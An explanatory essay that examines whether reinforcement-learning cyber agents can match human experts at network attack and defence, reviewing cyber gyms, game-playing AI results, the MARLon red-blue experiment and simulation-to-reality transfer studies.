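# Can cyber agents trained by reinforcement learning match or exceed human experts in attack and defence?

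## Red and blue roles, reinforcement learning, and what counts as matching an expert

A cyber agent is a program that attacks or defends a computer network by choosing a series of actions, such as scanning a range of addresses, isolating a server or restoring a laptop from a clean copy. Engineers have long automated parts of this work with scripts and hand-written rules, but they were slow to use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) note in *Autonomous Cyber Defence* that machine learning played almost no part in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest between fully automatic hacking systems hosted by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The Go program AlphaGo beat a human champion that same year. Software for training cyber agents began to spread only around 2021. Researchers have since trained agents for both attack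 and defence, and some hold that agents trained in a rich enough environment would choose their actions as well as human experts, or better. To test that claim, we need to know roughly what the experts do and how the training works, and above all to decide what "as well as" means.

### What the two sides do

Security exercises take their team colours from military war games. *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the red team as people authorised to imitate a likely adversary's attack on an organisation. The blue team defends the organisation's systems against the red team over a significant period and in realistic working conditions. A neutral white team referees, and its duties in NIST's *White Team* include enforcing the rules and scoring the teams.

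NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) runs a very large exercise called Locked Shields every year. According to CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026), 16 multinational teams had two days in 2026 to defend the power grid, 5G network and other systems of an invented country against about 8,000 attacks. They also had to handle international law, forensics and public communications. A red agent is a program that plays the attacker in such an exercise, and a blue agent plays the defender.

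In everyday work, by contrast, attack specialists usually carry out penetration tests, in which a client pays them to break into its systems and report how they did it. Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed twelve of these specialists, with an average of nine years' experience, for *Understanding Hackers' Work*. From hour to hour, the specialists mostly decide where to look next, relying heavily on having seen something similar before. They also decide how much attention to risk. In tests that start inside the client's network, they begin with quiet actions and move towards louder ones, holding back tools that might crash a service or set off an alarm. Very often they have to interpret ambiguous responses. An error may come from a security flaw, a working filter or a harmless bug, and what they try next depends on which it is. They can ask the client, but they try not to because it takes time.

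Defenders spend most of their hours on alerts. In a security operations centre (SOC), the office where analysts watch an organisation's systems, tier 1 analysts sort incoming alerts, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 does forensics and hunts for intruders that no alert has caught (*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, 2026). Banstola, Irving and colleagues studied tier 1 in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), with two of the researchers working as analysts in a university's SOC during fourteen months of fieldwork. For each alert, the analyst has to decide whether to close it as benign or escalate it. This requires a series of lookups, such as whether the outside address is known to be malicious, which internal machine communicated with it, and whose machine that is. Analysts spend most of the time copying values from one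 system into another, and only a small fraction of it on the judgement itself.

Analysts face tens of thousands of alerts a day, and only a negligible share turn out to be real compromises, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026). *SherAgent* (2026) describes a security operations centre where filtering still leaves hundreds of high-priority alerts a day, each of which takes an analyst 10 to 20 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 200 alerts take 50 hours of work. More than half of a sample of 596 alerts had no precedent that an analyst could look up.

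If an alert proves real, operators can respond by shutting down a machine, cutting off part of the network, or diverting suspicious traffic to a decoy. In *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, a doctoral thesis from KTH in Stockholm, Hammar (2024) describes this choice as a dilemma because every step that hampers the attacker may also interrupt the service the network exists to provide.

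### Reinforcement learning and the hidden opponent

Hammar's thesis also supplies the vocabulary. At each time step $t$ the network is in some *state* $s_t$, which includes which machines the attacker controls. The agent receives an *observation* $o_t$, such as a batch of alerts, and picks an *action* $a_t$. A *reward* $r_t$ follows, a single number that the designer has chosen to express how good or bad that moment was. For a defender it is usually a cost with a minus sign. The rule that turns what the agent has observed into its next action is the *policy*, $\pi$. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected *discounted return*:

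$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\,\right]$$

Here $T$ is the length of an episode (one complete run of the exercise), and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a loss a hundred steps away counts about 37 percent as much as the same loss now. A policy that maximises $J$ will therefore take a small loss now, such as a few minutes without email, to avoid a large one later.

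In chess both players see the whole board. A network defender sees alerts, and as Hammar and Stadler (2023), in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, put it in their model, has no certainty that an attacker is present at all. The defender can at best hold a *belief*, a probability for each possible state given everything observed and done so far. That makes the problem partially observed. It becomes a game because the attacker also chooses, and can change methods after meeting a defence. Hammar writes the defender's aim as

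$$\max_{\pi_D}\ \min_{\pi_A}\ J(\pi_D, \pi_A)$$

or in words: find the defence $\pi_D$ that does best against whichever attack $\pi_A$ hurts it most.

This formulation assumes that the attacker's gain is exactly the defender's loss and that the attacker sees everything, including the defender's alerts. Both assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, since a defender seldom knows what an intruder wants or can see. Neither describes a typical attacker very well. A thief who quietly copies files does not want the servers to fail, and the testers whom Happe and Cito interviewed spend much of their time guessing. A red agent on a realistic network therefore also faces a partially observed problem.

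Exact solutions are impractical to compute for networks of realistic size, because the computation often grows exponentially with the number of machines. Reinforcement learning gives approximate solutions without a guarantee, and Hammar notes that current methods often fail to converge when the attacker adapts. Many researchers avoid this difficulty by fixing the attacker's behaviour. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (Mavroudis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) treats the red side as part of the blue agent's environment for this reason. The alternative is joint training, in which a red and a blue agent learn against each other, and each one's improvement changes the problem the other must solve.

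Many of these agents are trained with policy-gradient methods. The policy is a neural network that turns an observation into a probability for each action, and training adjusts the network's weights. The current policy plays a batch of episodes. For each action it took, the training program compares the return that followed with an estimate of the usual return from that situation, and the difference is the action's *advantage*. The weights then shift so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely in similar situations and actions with a negative one less likely. Too large a step on one batch can ruin a good policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, a method that limits the step. PPO tracks the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a band,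 commonly 0.8 to 1.2. For example, if the policy isolated a server with probability 0.10 and this worked out well, the update gains nothing from raising the probability past 0.12 until the policy has played new episodes. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, training with the limit averaged 0.82 and training without it averaged −0.39.

### When to restore a host

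A single decision shows what all this machinery has to learn. A host (any computer on the network) may or may not be compromised. Restoring it from a clean copy costs 10, mostly in lost work. Leaving it alone costs nothing if it is healthy and 50 if it is compromised. Let $p$ be the probability of compromise. Waiting then costs $50p$ on average, and restoring costs 10 whatever the truth is, so the defender should restore when

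$$50p > 10, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 0.2.$$

The arithmetic is trivial once $p$ is known. Estimating $p$ is the hard part. Suppose that one host in a hundred is compromised, that an alert fires on 90 percent of compromised hosts in a given hour, and that it also fires on 5 percent of healthy ones. After one alert, Bayes' rule gives

$$p = \frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.15,$$

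and the defender should wait. If a second, independent alert fires on the same host, $p$ jumps to about 0.77 and the defender should restore at once.

So the agent needs to learn how common compromise is, and how often alerts fire on compromised and on healthy hosts. It also needs some memory, because the meaning of a second alert depends on the first. All of these quantities can vary between networks. On Hammar's test network, the number of alerts rose and fell with the number of ordinary customers, so a count that suggests an attack at night may be normal at noon. A neural network need not compute $p$ explicitly, but it has to act as if it had. It can only learn the frequencies it trained on. If the agent had trained in a simulator where false alarms hit 1 percent of healthy hosts instead of 5, its estimate after one alert would be about 0.48, and it would restore machines that it should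 leave alone.

Real defenders face this choice repeatedly, which tends to lower the threshold below 0.2. An intruder left alone today is probably still there tomorrow, so waiting does more harm than the one-step calculation suggests. Hammar and Stadler (2024), in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, proved that under fairly mild conditions an optimal policy still restores a host exactly when the estimated probability of compromise reaches a threshold. The main condition is that high-priority alerts become more likely during an intrusion. Where the operator also restores every host on a schedule, the threshold rises as the scheduled date approaches, because the host will soon be restored anyway.

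This example is small enough for a hand-written rule, and Mavroudis and colleagues advise using rules wherever an expert can easily spell out the steps. Reinforcement learning is worth using when a task requires a sequence of actions and nobody has an accurate model of the network to plan with.

### Simulators, emulated networks, ranges, and the agents that use them

A *simulation* is a mathematical model, with no real computers, that takes an action and returns the next state. Hammar's simulations run in milliseconds. A *cyber gym* is a simulation with a standard interface, so that any learning program can send it actions and get back observations and rewards. An *emulated network* runs real operating systems and tools on virtual machines, or on the lighter software containers that Hammar used. It behaves much more like a real network than a simulation does, but its commands run in real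 time. A *cyber range* is a purpose-built network of real machines on which people or programs can practise attack and defence, though operators often host those machines virtually, so the distinction between a range and an emulated network isn't sharp.

So much training happens in gyms because they are fast. In *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) write that training takes thousands to millions of practice rounds, each starting from a freshly reset network, which rules out training on a live one. Gyms gain this speed by being less realistic. The standard gym they examined always showed the blue agent what the red agent had just done, which removes most of the problem in the restoring example. They instead set detection probabilities that they considered realistic, such as 50 percent for creating a new user account and 5 percent for a new session, and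 found that the agent's performance depended heavily on such settings.

The term "cyber agent" covers two very different kinds of program. A *gym-trained agent* is a small neural network that starts untrained and learns in a cyber gym. Lohn and colleagues give figures for a well-known example, the second CAGE challenge, a public competition in network defence. The simulated network had 13 computers, and the agent received 62 observations and could choose among 158 actions, of which the winning entry used only 36. The winning entry's neural networks had 20,938 parameters in total, compared with 8.2 million for AlphaGo. A gym-trained agent usually has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so adding a computer or a new kind of countermeasure generally means retraining it from scratch.

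A *language-model agent* is a large language model that uses software tools over many steps, usually after some reinforcement learning of its own. Because it reads logs and writes commands as text, it can at least attempt to work on a network it has not seen before. One such agent, which Banstola and colleagues built for their SOC, alternates between reasoning about what evidence is missing and calling a tool to fetch it, then drafts a report for the analyst. Its designers gave it a fixed set of read-only tools, so how freely an agent may act depends partly on its owner's decision as well as on the model's abilities.

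A score from one kind of agent is little evidence about the other. A tiny neural network's success at defending 13 simulated computers is no evidence about language models, and we can't conclude that gym training works because a language model broke into a range.

### Three meanings of matching an expert

In the most modest sense, an agent matches an expert if it chooses as well as the expert from a fixed menu of actions. Both get the same observations and options, and whichever collects more reward has chosen better. Gyms measure this cleanly, but the menu leaves out most of what makes the human an expert. An analyst limited to 158 actions cannot ring the owner of a suspicious laptop or notice that two departments are moving offices this week. Matching that analyst is a real result, but only about choice under those restrictions.

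A stronger meaning is *reaching the same outcome on a bounded task*. The task has a fixed starting point, a fixed goal and usually a time limit, and contestants may use any method. Capture-the-flag contests, in which players prove that they have solved a security puzzle by recovering a hidden string, have this form. So does an internal network test whose goal is control of the administrator's account, which Happe and Cito's interviewees said takes one or two people 7 to 10 days. Outcomes can overstate an agent's skill, because an agent that makes worse choices than an expert may still finish first by making many more of them per hour. This hardly matters in a puzzle, but it matters a great deal on a network where somebody is watching for suspicious activity.

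The most demanding meaning of matching an expert is *doing the whole job over months*. In Happe and Cito's interviews, a full red-team operation took three or four people more than 30 days. The team starts with an objective and a company's name, works out how the company functions, imitates its normal traffic to stay unnoticed, and builds up knowledge of the target that a colleague who joins halfway through lacks. Defence has no end date. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts reused the assistant's output in more than 90 percent of the cases examined, which is a strong result on the bounded task of gathering evidence and writing it up. The analysts still made the final decision on each ticket. They knew the university's users and systems and were responsible for any mistakes.

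Each meaning also needs a baseline. *Hand-written rules* are easy to run and give the same answer every time, but beating them shows only that the agent is better than one particular set of rules, which may be poor if it was written in a hurry. *Estimated expert hours* rate a task by how long a specialist would need for it. They allow comparisons on tasks that no human has attempted under the same conditions, but they are only as accurate as the guess. Banstola and colleagues relied partly on such guesses when they put the time saved by the assistant's heaviest users at 30 to 50 percent, because they had recorded how long tickets took with the assistant but had only the analysts' own reports for manual work.

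Testing an agent against *real professionals* working on the same task in the same conditions is much better, but also much more expensive. Professionals also vary in experience. The twelve people in Happe and Cito's study averaged nine years of experience with a standard deviation of six and a half, so an agent that matches "a professional" may have matched a relative beginner. *The best human team* is the hardest standard. An agent can fall well short of it and still beat most people who do the work for a living, and that may be the more important comparison for an organisation with no security staff.

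## The view that a rich enough training environment produces expert agents

Security teams have long had tools that carry out an attack step or a repair on command, but a person usually decides which step comes next. Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, want agents trained by reinforcement learning (RL) to take over that decision. They write that such agents may show human-level or even superior intelligence in choosing their actions, "depending on the sophistication of the RL training environment". Their claim covers only how gym-trained agents choose actions, which is the most modest sense of matching an expert. They still expect contests between human teams to keep a place, because attack and defence both take ingenuity.

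Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents*, set a higher goal of blue agents with "a superhuman level of decision proficiency" that can defeat experienced attackers. Li Li, of Canada's defence research agency, co-wrote both papers, which start from a shortage of experts. A red-team member needs years of training, an exercise takes weeks or months to prepare and run, and its findings depend on who is on the team. Li and colleagues think a strong blue agent needs an intelligent red opponent to learn from, so they work on the red agent first.

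### An argument in three premises

Kunz and colleagues don't explain why a better environment should produce an expert. Other researchers have supplied the reasoning in pieces, and put together it runs roughly like this:

1. Attacking or defending a network is a sequential game, in which each move changes what both sides can do later.
2. Reinforcement learning has beaten human experts at games of this kind.
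3. The learning algorithms are already good enough, and what is missing is an environment that represents networks well enough to train in.

If all three hold, somebody who builds the right environment should get an expert agent out of it.

Oesch and colleagues compare the contest between cyber attackers and defenders to the video game StarCraft, because both have huge numbers of possible states and actions. Since reinforcement learning has beaten people at Go and StarCraft, they call it a natural choice for defensive agents. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 25 specialists from universities, companies and governments, argues that algorithms such as PPO "are not the main bottlenecks". In their view, the hard part is posing a defence problem in a form that an agent can learn from. Lohn and colleagues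 predict that "greater fidelity will lead to more capable cyber defense agents", though they add that there is no guarantee of success.

Oesch and colleagues also acknowledge the weak point in their comparison with Go. Go has one set of rules, but in network defence "there is no single game and the game itself changes". A payment-card company may care most about keeping data secret and another firm about keeping its services running, and attackers are always looking for moves the rules don't cover. The designer therefore has to pick a game before training starts, and the agent can become an expert only at that game.

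The large number of possible actions is less of a problem than it looks. Lohn and colleagues imagine ten computers, each with ten programs that each have ten security settings. This gives 1,000 possible actions, compared with at most 361 in Go. But the agent that learned the video game Dota 2 could consider up to about 80,000, so today's gyms are far from the limit of what reinforcement learning can handle.

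### Go, StarCraft and Dota

AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games before it beat the champion Lee Sedol, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started AlphaGo Zero from random moves and had it play 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee. A larger version played 29 million games in 40 days, then won 89 out of 100 games against a program that had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

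They also trained a network of the same design to imitate strong human players. The imitator was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program played much better Go. This is the most attractive result for people who want superhuman defenders, because it means the skill of the available teachers need not limit the agent. The method also worked for other games. A later program, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with a single design, as *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts.

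Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero was given perfect knowledge of the rules, the legal moves in every position, automatic scoring, and the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated or reflected. The rules helped during play as well as in training, because the program used them to try out many continuations before each move. With this lookahead, its Elo rating was 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Without lookahead, the same neural network rated 3,055, well below the 3,739 of the program that beat Lee. A defender on a real computer network has no exact rules for looking ahead, and the agents that Kunz and colleagues trained act without lookahead.

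StarCraft II is closer to network defence because each player sees only what their own units can see. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes an agent that beat two professionals 5–0 each. Training ran thousands of copies of the game in parallel for 14 days and gave each agent up to 200 years of play. In those matches the agent could read a list of every visible unit on the map, while its human opponents had to move a camera around to see them. A prototype that also had to move the camera, and had trained for only seven days, lost an exhibition game to one of the same professionals.

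The finished version used the camera and had limits on how fast it could act. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained it for 44 days and entered it anonymously in the game's public rankings, where it placed above 99.8 percent of ranked players. Strategies in StarCraft beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent that practises only against its latest self can keep switching strategies without improving. The researchers therefore trained a league of agents, some of which existed only to find weaknesses in the main ones. The anonymous matches couldn't test whether a person who played the agent repeatedly would also find a weakness. This matters for security because an intruder can often try the same defence many times.

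Dota 2 is a five-against-five team game that also hides most of the map, and a match involves about 20,000 decisions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, an agent trained for ten months. It beat the reigning world champions 2–0 and then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public, counting as wins 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. OpenAI (2019) put its experience at about 45,000 years of play, up from 10,000 when an earlier version lost to professionals in 2018.

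OpenAI Five received the state of the game as data instead of reading a screen, and hand-written scripts made some decisions, such as the order in which to buy equipment. It also played with only 17 of the game's 117 characters. OpenAI tried enlarging the pool to 25. Although it could run the game as often as it liked, the system's play with the additional characters reached only about the 95th percentile of human players and was improving too slowly to be ready for the champions.

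These results show that agents trained by reinforcement learning can beat experts at long games with hidden information. But in all three cases the agents trained in the game itself. The Dota agent, for example, played the champions at the same game it had practised, apart from any surprises they had prepared. Skill learned in a cyber gym, by contrast, may not carry over to a real network. OpenAI also conceded that the amount of experience its agent needed "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment".

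### Is the environment all that is missing?

Dota is the best evidence that a rich enough training environment might produce expert agents. OpenAI had expected to need sophisticated new algorithms but found that it mainly needed scale. Its Dota system, OpenAI Five, learned with PPO, the algorithm Kunz and colleagues later used on their simulated network. Li and colleagues saw something similar on a small emulated network, where they trained red agents to take over the server that controls everyone's accounts. PPO and another algorithm produced equally good attacks in the end, although the other algorithm learned much faster.

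The StarCraft results count against this view, because reinforcement learning still needed human help even with a perfect simulator. AlphaStar began by imitating records of human games, and imitation alone put it above 84 percent of ranked players. Vinyals and colleagues then used smaller training runs to measure how much the records helped. The agent's test rating was 1,540 with full use of the human data and 149 without any, which was below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. A longer run might have narrowed the gap, but the researchers judged that an agent exploring on its own was very unlikely to find a good strategy that takes thousands of correct steps to carry out.

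Hicks and colleagues value reinforcement learning because it can learn from interaction alone, without human knowledge, and attackers often exploit designers' assumptions. But if network defence is more like StarCraft than Go, a gym-trained agent may need records of experts at work as well as a good gym. Lohn and colleagues suggest using such records to get an agent started, but private companies hold much of this data and treat it as confidential. Like AlphaStar, a language-model agent learns from human data, in its case writing, before any reinforcement learning begins.

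Another experiment by Vinyals and colleagues supports the environment builders' view. During training, the part of AlphaStar that estimated who was winning received the opponent's hidden information, but the part that chose the moves did not. In a test against fixed opponents, this raised the average win rate from 22 to 82 percent. A cyber gym can provide the same help, because the program running it tracks exactly which machines the attacker controls.

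The environments started out simple. Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) introduced CyberBattleSim, a free cyber gym in which an attacker moves from machine to machine through a simulated company network. Microsoft called the simulation "simplistic", as Windows Central's *Microsoft took a lesson from video games to secure PCs with AI* reported, and regarded this as a safeguard because agents trained in it could not be used directly against real systems. More recent gyms are richer. In *NetForge RL* (2026), the blue agents read imitation security logs and the red agent can learn alongside them. A stripped-down version runs 250,000 steps a second. But *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of realistic environments for training and testing among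 the field's main problems.

Hicks and colleagues add that realism alone won't be enough. A designer can copy every server in a network and still give the agent useless observations or a misleading reward. "Sophistication" therefore has to include how well the designer has posed the task, and the experiment by Kunz and colleagues illustrates how much that can matter.

### Training red and blue together on ten nodes

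CyberBattleSim's original defender could not learn and reset machines at random. Kunz and colleagues added a trainable defender, the blue agent, and a way to train it at the same time as the attacker, the red agent. They called the result MARLon. Their test network had 10 nodes, including a website and some cloud storage. The red agent could exploit a weakness on a machine it held or on another machine, or use stolen credentials to take a machine over. The blue agent could reset a node to remove the attacker, block or allow a type of traffic, and stop or start a service.

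Each MARLon agent trained for 300,000 steps in episodes of up to 2,000 steps, the equivalent of only 150 full-length episodes. At its peak, OpenAI Five used about 2.9 million time steps for a single update of its weights, nearly ten times the MARLon agent's total.

Red earned points for progress through the network. Blue's reward at each step was red's with the sign reversed:

$$r^{\text{blue}}_t = -\,r^{\text{red}}_t$$

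Blue's highest possible score was therefore zero. It also had to keep 60 percent of the network available, or it lost 5,000 points and the episode ended. When both sides acted at random, blue broke this rule after about 140 steps, and the average scores were 61.2 for red and −5,061.2 for blue.

Blue's task is much easier in this game than in the problem of when to restore a host, because MARLon's blue agent receives a list of exactly which nodes are infected. It also incurs no direct penalty for resetting a healthy machine as long as availability stays above the limit. Kunz and colleagues acknowledge that blue has an advantage because it has a complete view of the network and the layout forces red through a few critical nodes.

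Small choices in the set-up had large effects. Many of the actions that a learning agent tries are impossible, such as connecting with a password it doesn't have, and MARLon replaces each of these with a random possible one. In a trial with no defender, Kunz and colleagues used the same algorithm and network to compare three ways of rewarding a red agent that tried an impossible action. When they deducted a point, the agent learned to avoid the "connect" action altogether, because it often failed, and scored 0. It scored 283 when it kept the replacement action's reward, and 359 when it received a reward of zero.

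At first, the jointly trained red agent scored 6 against its blue partner and 6 on a network with no defender, far worse than acting at random. The cause was the availability rule, which ended the episode whenever blue shut down too much of the network. Blue did this often early in training, so red kept having to restart its attack and rarely got far enough to learn what to do deeper in the network. By the time blue had learned to respect the limit, it was also good enough to keep red out. When Kunz and colleagues kept the 5,000-point penalty but let the episode continue, red scored 96 against its partner and about 310 on an undefended network.

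They then tested several pairings. The red agents "trained alone" had learned on an undefended network. The blue agent "trained separately" had learned against a red agent that acted at random. A2C is a policy-gradient method related to PPO.

| Red agent | Blue agent | Red's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, trained alone | None | 320.6 | 286.5 to 354.7 |
| A2C, trained alone | PPO, trained separately | 127.1 | 75.0 to 179.2 |
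| A2C, trained alone | PPO, trained jointly | 98.5 | 75.9 to 121.1 |
| PPO, trained alone | None | 320.2 | 288.7 to 351.7 |
| PPO, trained alone | PPO, trained jointly | 137.8 | 86.1 to 189.5 |
| PPO, trained jointly | None | 117.9 | 106.3 to 129.5 |
| PPO, trained jointly | PPO, trained jointly | 96.4 | 79.0 to 113.8 |

A trained defender clearly helped. The A2C attacker's score fell from about 321 with no defender to 127 against the separately trained blue agent, and the confidence intervals are far apart. But Kunz and colleagues report no result for a simple rule such as "reset any infected node", which would have been easy to write because the defender can see every infection.

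Their more interesting conclusion, that joint training makes a better defender, has much weaker support. It rests mainly on the difference between 127.1 and 98.5, and the interval around the lower score lies entirely inside the interval around the higher one. Overlapping intervals can still hide a real difference, so it is worth working out the margin on the difference itself. Treating the two results as independent gives

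$$28.6 \pm \sqrt{52.1^2 + 22.6^2} \approx 28.6 \pm 57.$$

The true difference could be anywhere from about 28 points in favour of separate training to about 85 in favour of joint training. The jointly trained agent's results varied less between episodes, so it may at least be steadier. But the averages come from repeated episodes, typically 25 at a time, with saved agents, so they don't measure how much the result would change if the agents were retrained. Hicks and colleagues insist on several independent training runs for this reason.

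Kunz and colleagues also report two different scores for the jointly trained red agent on an undefended network, 309.7 in one table and 117.9 in a later one, and do not explain the difference. Both tables give its score against its blue partner as 96.4. If 309.7 is right, joint training produced an attacker about as good as one trained alone, and the blue partner cut its score by more than two thirds. A score of 117.9 would mean that joint training produced a weak attacker and that the blue partner cut its score by less than a fifth. The lower figure better fits their conclusion that joint training has no obvious benefit for red.

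A larger difficulty is that no human took part. No security analyst defended the ten nodes with blue's five kinds of action, and no penetration tester attacked them, so we can't tell whether a professional defender would have allowed red more or less than its score of 99. The experiment also used a single network at a single level of detail, while the claim is about what happens as environments become more sophisticated. To test the claim, researchers would have to give people and agents the same role in a series of increasingly rich environments and see whether the agents catch up. They would also have to decide beforehand how rich is rich enough, because otherwise a supporter could blame any failure on a poor environment. Although their experiment didn't test the claim, Kunz and colleagues gave a good reason to take it seriously by showing that small agents can learn useful defence from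 very little practice in a crude training environment.

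## The view that agents master the simulator and not the network

Kunz and colleagues' agents competed over a ten-node network that exists only inside CyberBattleSim. Sceptics think this matters more than any score, because an agent that trains in a simulator gets better at the simulator, including the parts that are inaccurate. Roboticists call the difference between a simulation and the real world the *reality gap*. In *CybORG*, Standen, Lucas and colleagues (2021) introduced the training environment of the same name, on which the CAGE challenges run, and warned that cyber agents face this gap too, because a simulation may leave out information that an agent needs.

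### What a menu item leaves out

NetSecGame is a gym in which an attacking agent breaks into a machine with a single action, "exploit service". The agent chooses a machine to attack from, a target and a service on the target. If the gym's conditions for success are met, the agent controls the target at the next step. Some gyms add a fixed chance of failure. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Lukáš, Shin and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,034 possible actions in a scenario with 11 hosts, and every attack in that scenario is a sequence of these actions.

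A penetration tester who wants the same result has to work out which version of the service is running, find a technique that suits it, and adapt the technique if it doesn't quite fit. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026) lists mismatched versions, delayed or indirect signs of success, and services that behave unpredictably among the things simulators leave out. The gym's designer has dealt with all of this in advance, so the agent only has to decide which machine to attack next, and when.

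That decision is part of an expert's skill. But the best human attackers also find new flaws, while the agent can use only those already built into the simulator. A newly discovered flaw gives an attacker a new action, which may get past defences that stop all the old ones. Standen and colleagues note that the available actions change far faster in security than in games or robotics. Most simulators need reworking for every new action or vulnerability, according to *Enabling A Network AI Gym for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023). Kunz and colleagues themselves criticised older attack tools for using only known vulnerabilities, and an agent trained in CyberBattleSim has the same limitation.

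Simulators also give defenders few actions. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) notes that CybORG lacks the range of actions available to human operators. Yawning Titan, another environment for training defensive agents, is less realistic. *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), a review, found that Yawning Titan's actions don't correspond to realistic ones and concluded that its builders meant it for testing algorithms quickly.

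The blue agent's observations are often even less realistic than its actions. Oesch and colleagues examined the version of CybORG used in the second CAGE challenge, which shows the blue agent the attacker's last action and a list of how far the attacker has compromised each host. No analyst has such a list, and working out which machines an intruder controls can take up most of an investigation. Oesch and colleagues designed a replacement that gives the agent alerts from simulated detectors, each of which has its own chance of catching a given action. An agent trained on these alerts did at least as well as one with the original list, but the detectors in that trial were perfect.

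All models simplify, and an agent that has learned a good order of moves in a simplified network might still use it well in a real one. Researchers can test whether it does.

### From the simulator to virtual machines

Standen and colleagues built CybORG for such tests. They defined each action both as a change in the simulated network and as a command that runs on a real operating system. Their original experiment used three hosts, one of them the attacker's own. The attacking agent had to gain full control of an internal server, which took at least seven steps. Every training run in the simulator produced an agent that could do this within ten steps.

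They then ran 21 of these agents ten times each on virtual machines with professional attack tools. Of the 210 runs, 139 (66 percent) succeeded. Almost half of the agents succeeded every time, but four failed every time, accounting for 40 of the 71 failures. An unreliable exploit would be unlikely to fail that consistently by chance. One agent failed because it didn't route its attack around a firewall. It had probably learned to rely on a quirk in the simulator's observations that the virtual machines didn't reproduce.

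The 66 percent figure comes from a tiny network in 2021, and Standen and colleagues treated the failures partly as a guide to fixing the simulator, so it is weak evidence about current gyms. The variation between agents has more lasting relevance, because all 21 had passed the same test in simulation and their passes did not show which agents would always work and which never would.

A later, even smaller test went better. *NASimEmu* (2023) describes an attacker that trained in simulation and then ran on an emulated network of ten virtual hosts. It got past the firewall and recovered the sensitive data within 17 steps, though a few of its scans were pointless. This was a single demonstration, so it gives no failure rate.

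Li and colleagues tried to remove the gap between simulator and network. Their system, CyGIL, automatically generates its simulator from records of an emulated network, so that agents practise with the same actions and observations they will have later. Collecting enough records is difficult. *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023) acknowledges that the first version had to finish training an agent on the emulated network before it had enough data to build the simulator, and by then that agent no longer needed it. The group therefore combined training in the emulator and the simulator, and described its results as preliminary.

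Saika and colleagues tested whether an attacker could move between simulators, which is cheaper than moving to real machines and should be easier. They trained the attacker in Cyberwheel and ran it in NetSecGame without retraining. A hand-written translator turned each choice, such as "take the attack on this host one stage further", into whatever action NetSecGame offered for that stage. The attacker won 99.1 percent of its episodes in Cyberwheel and 47.4 percent in NetSecGame, where random actions won 0.2 percent. It therefore kept much of its skill, but its win rate fell by more than half.

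Saika and colleagues also trained a neural network to make the two gyms' observations look alike. With it, the attacker won 60.5 percent of the time in Cyberwheel, where it had trained, and 45.2 percent in NetSecGame. They correctly report that this cut the gap by 70 percent, but the gap shrank because the attacker got worse in Cyberwheel, and it did no better in NetSecGame. The network was much more useful in CyberBattleSim, whose observations are less like Cyberwheel's. The attacker won none of its 20 episodes there with the translator alone, and all 20 when the network was added.

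For emulated machines, Saika and colleagues report only how closely the transferred attackers' mix of actions resembled that of an attacker native to the gym. On a measure where 0 means an identical mix, two translated attackers scored 0.087 and 0.085, and an untranslated one scored 0.111. A similar mix is weak evidence of success, because an attacker can use scans and exploits in the right proportions and still aim them at the wrong machines. Saika and colleagues leave full transfer to emulation as an open problem.

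### New opponents and new addresses

An agent can also fail in the simulator it was trained in. Kunz and colleagues noticed that a defender trained against a PPO attacker did well against that attacker but poorly against an A2C attacker. The network and the available actions were the same, and only the attacker's behaviour had changed.

The winner of the second CAGE challenge failed more severely when its attackers were slowed down. The competition used two scripted attackers, one that went straight for its target and one that wandered through the network. The winning entry, from a team at Cardiff, had a specialist policy for each and a hand-written test for deciding which attacker it was facing. King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, slowed both attackers by having them do nothing on about half of their turns,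 which should have helped the defender. But the Cardiff agent misidentified the slowed wandering attacker as the direct one and used the wrong policy. In the worst case, its penalty grew by 1,982 percent.

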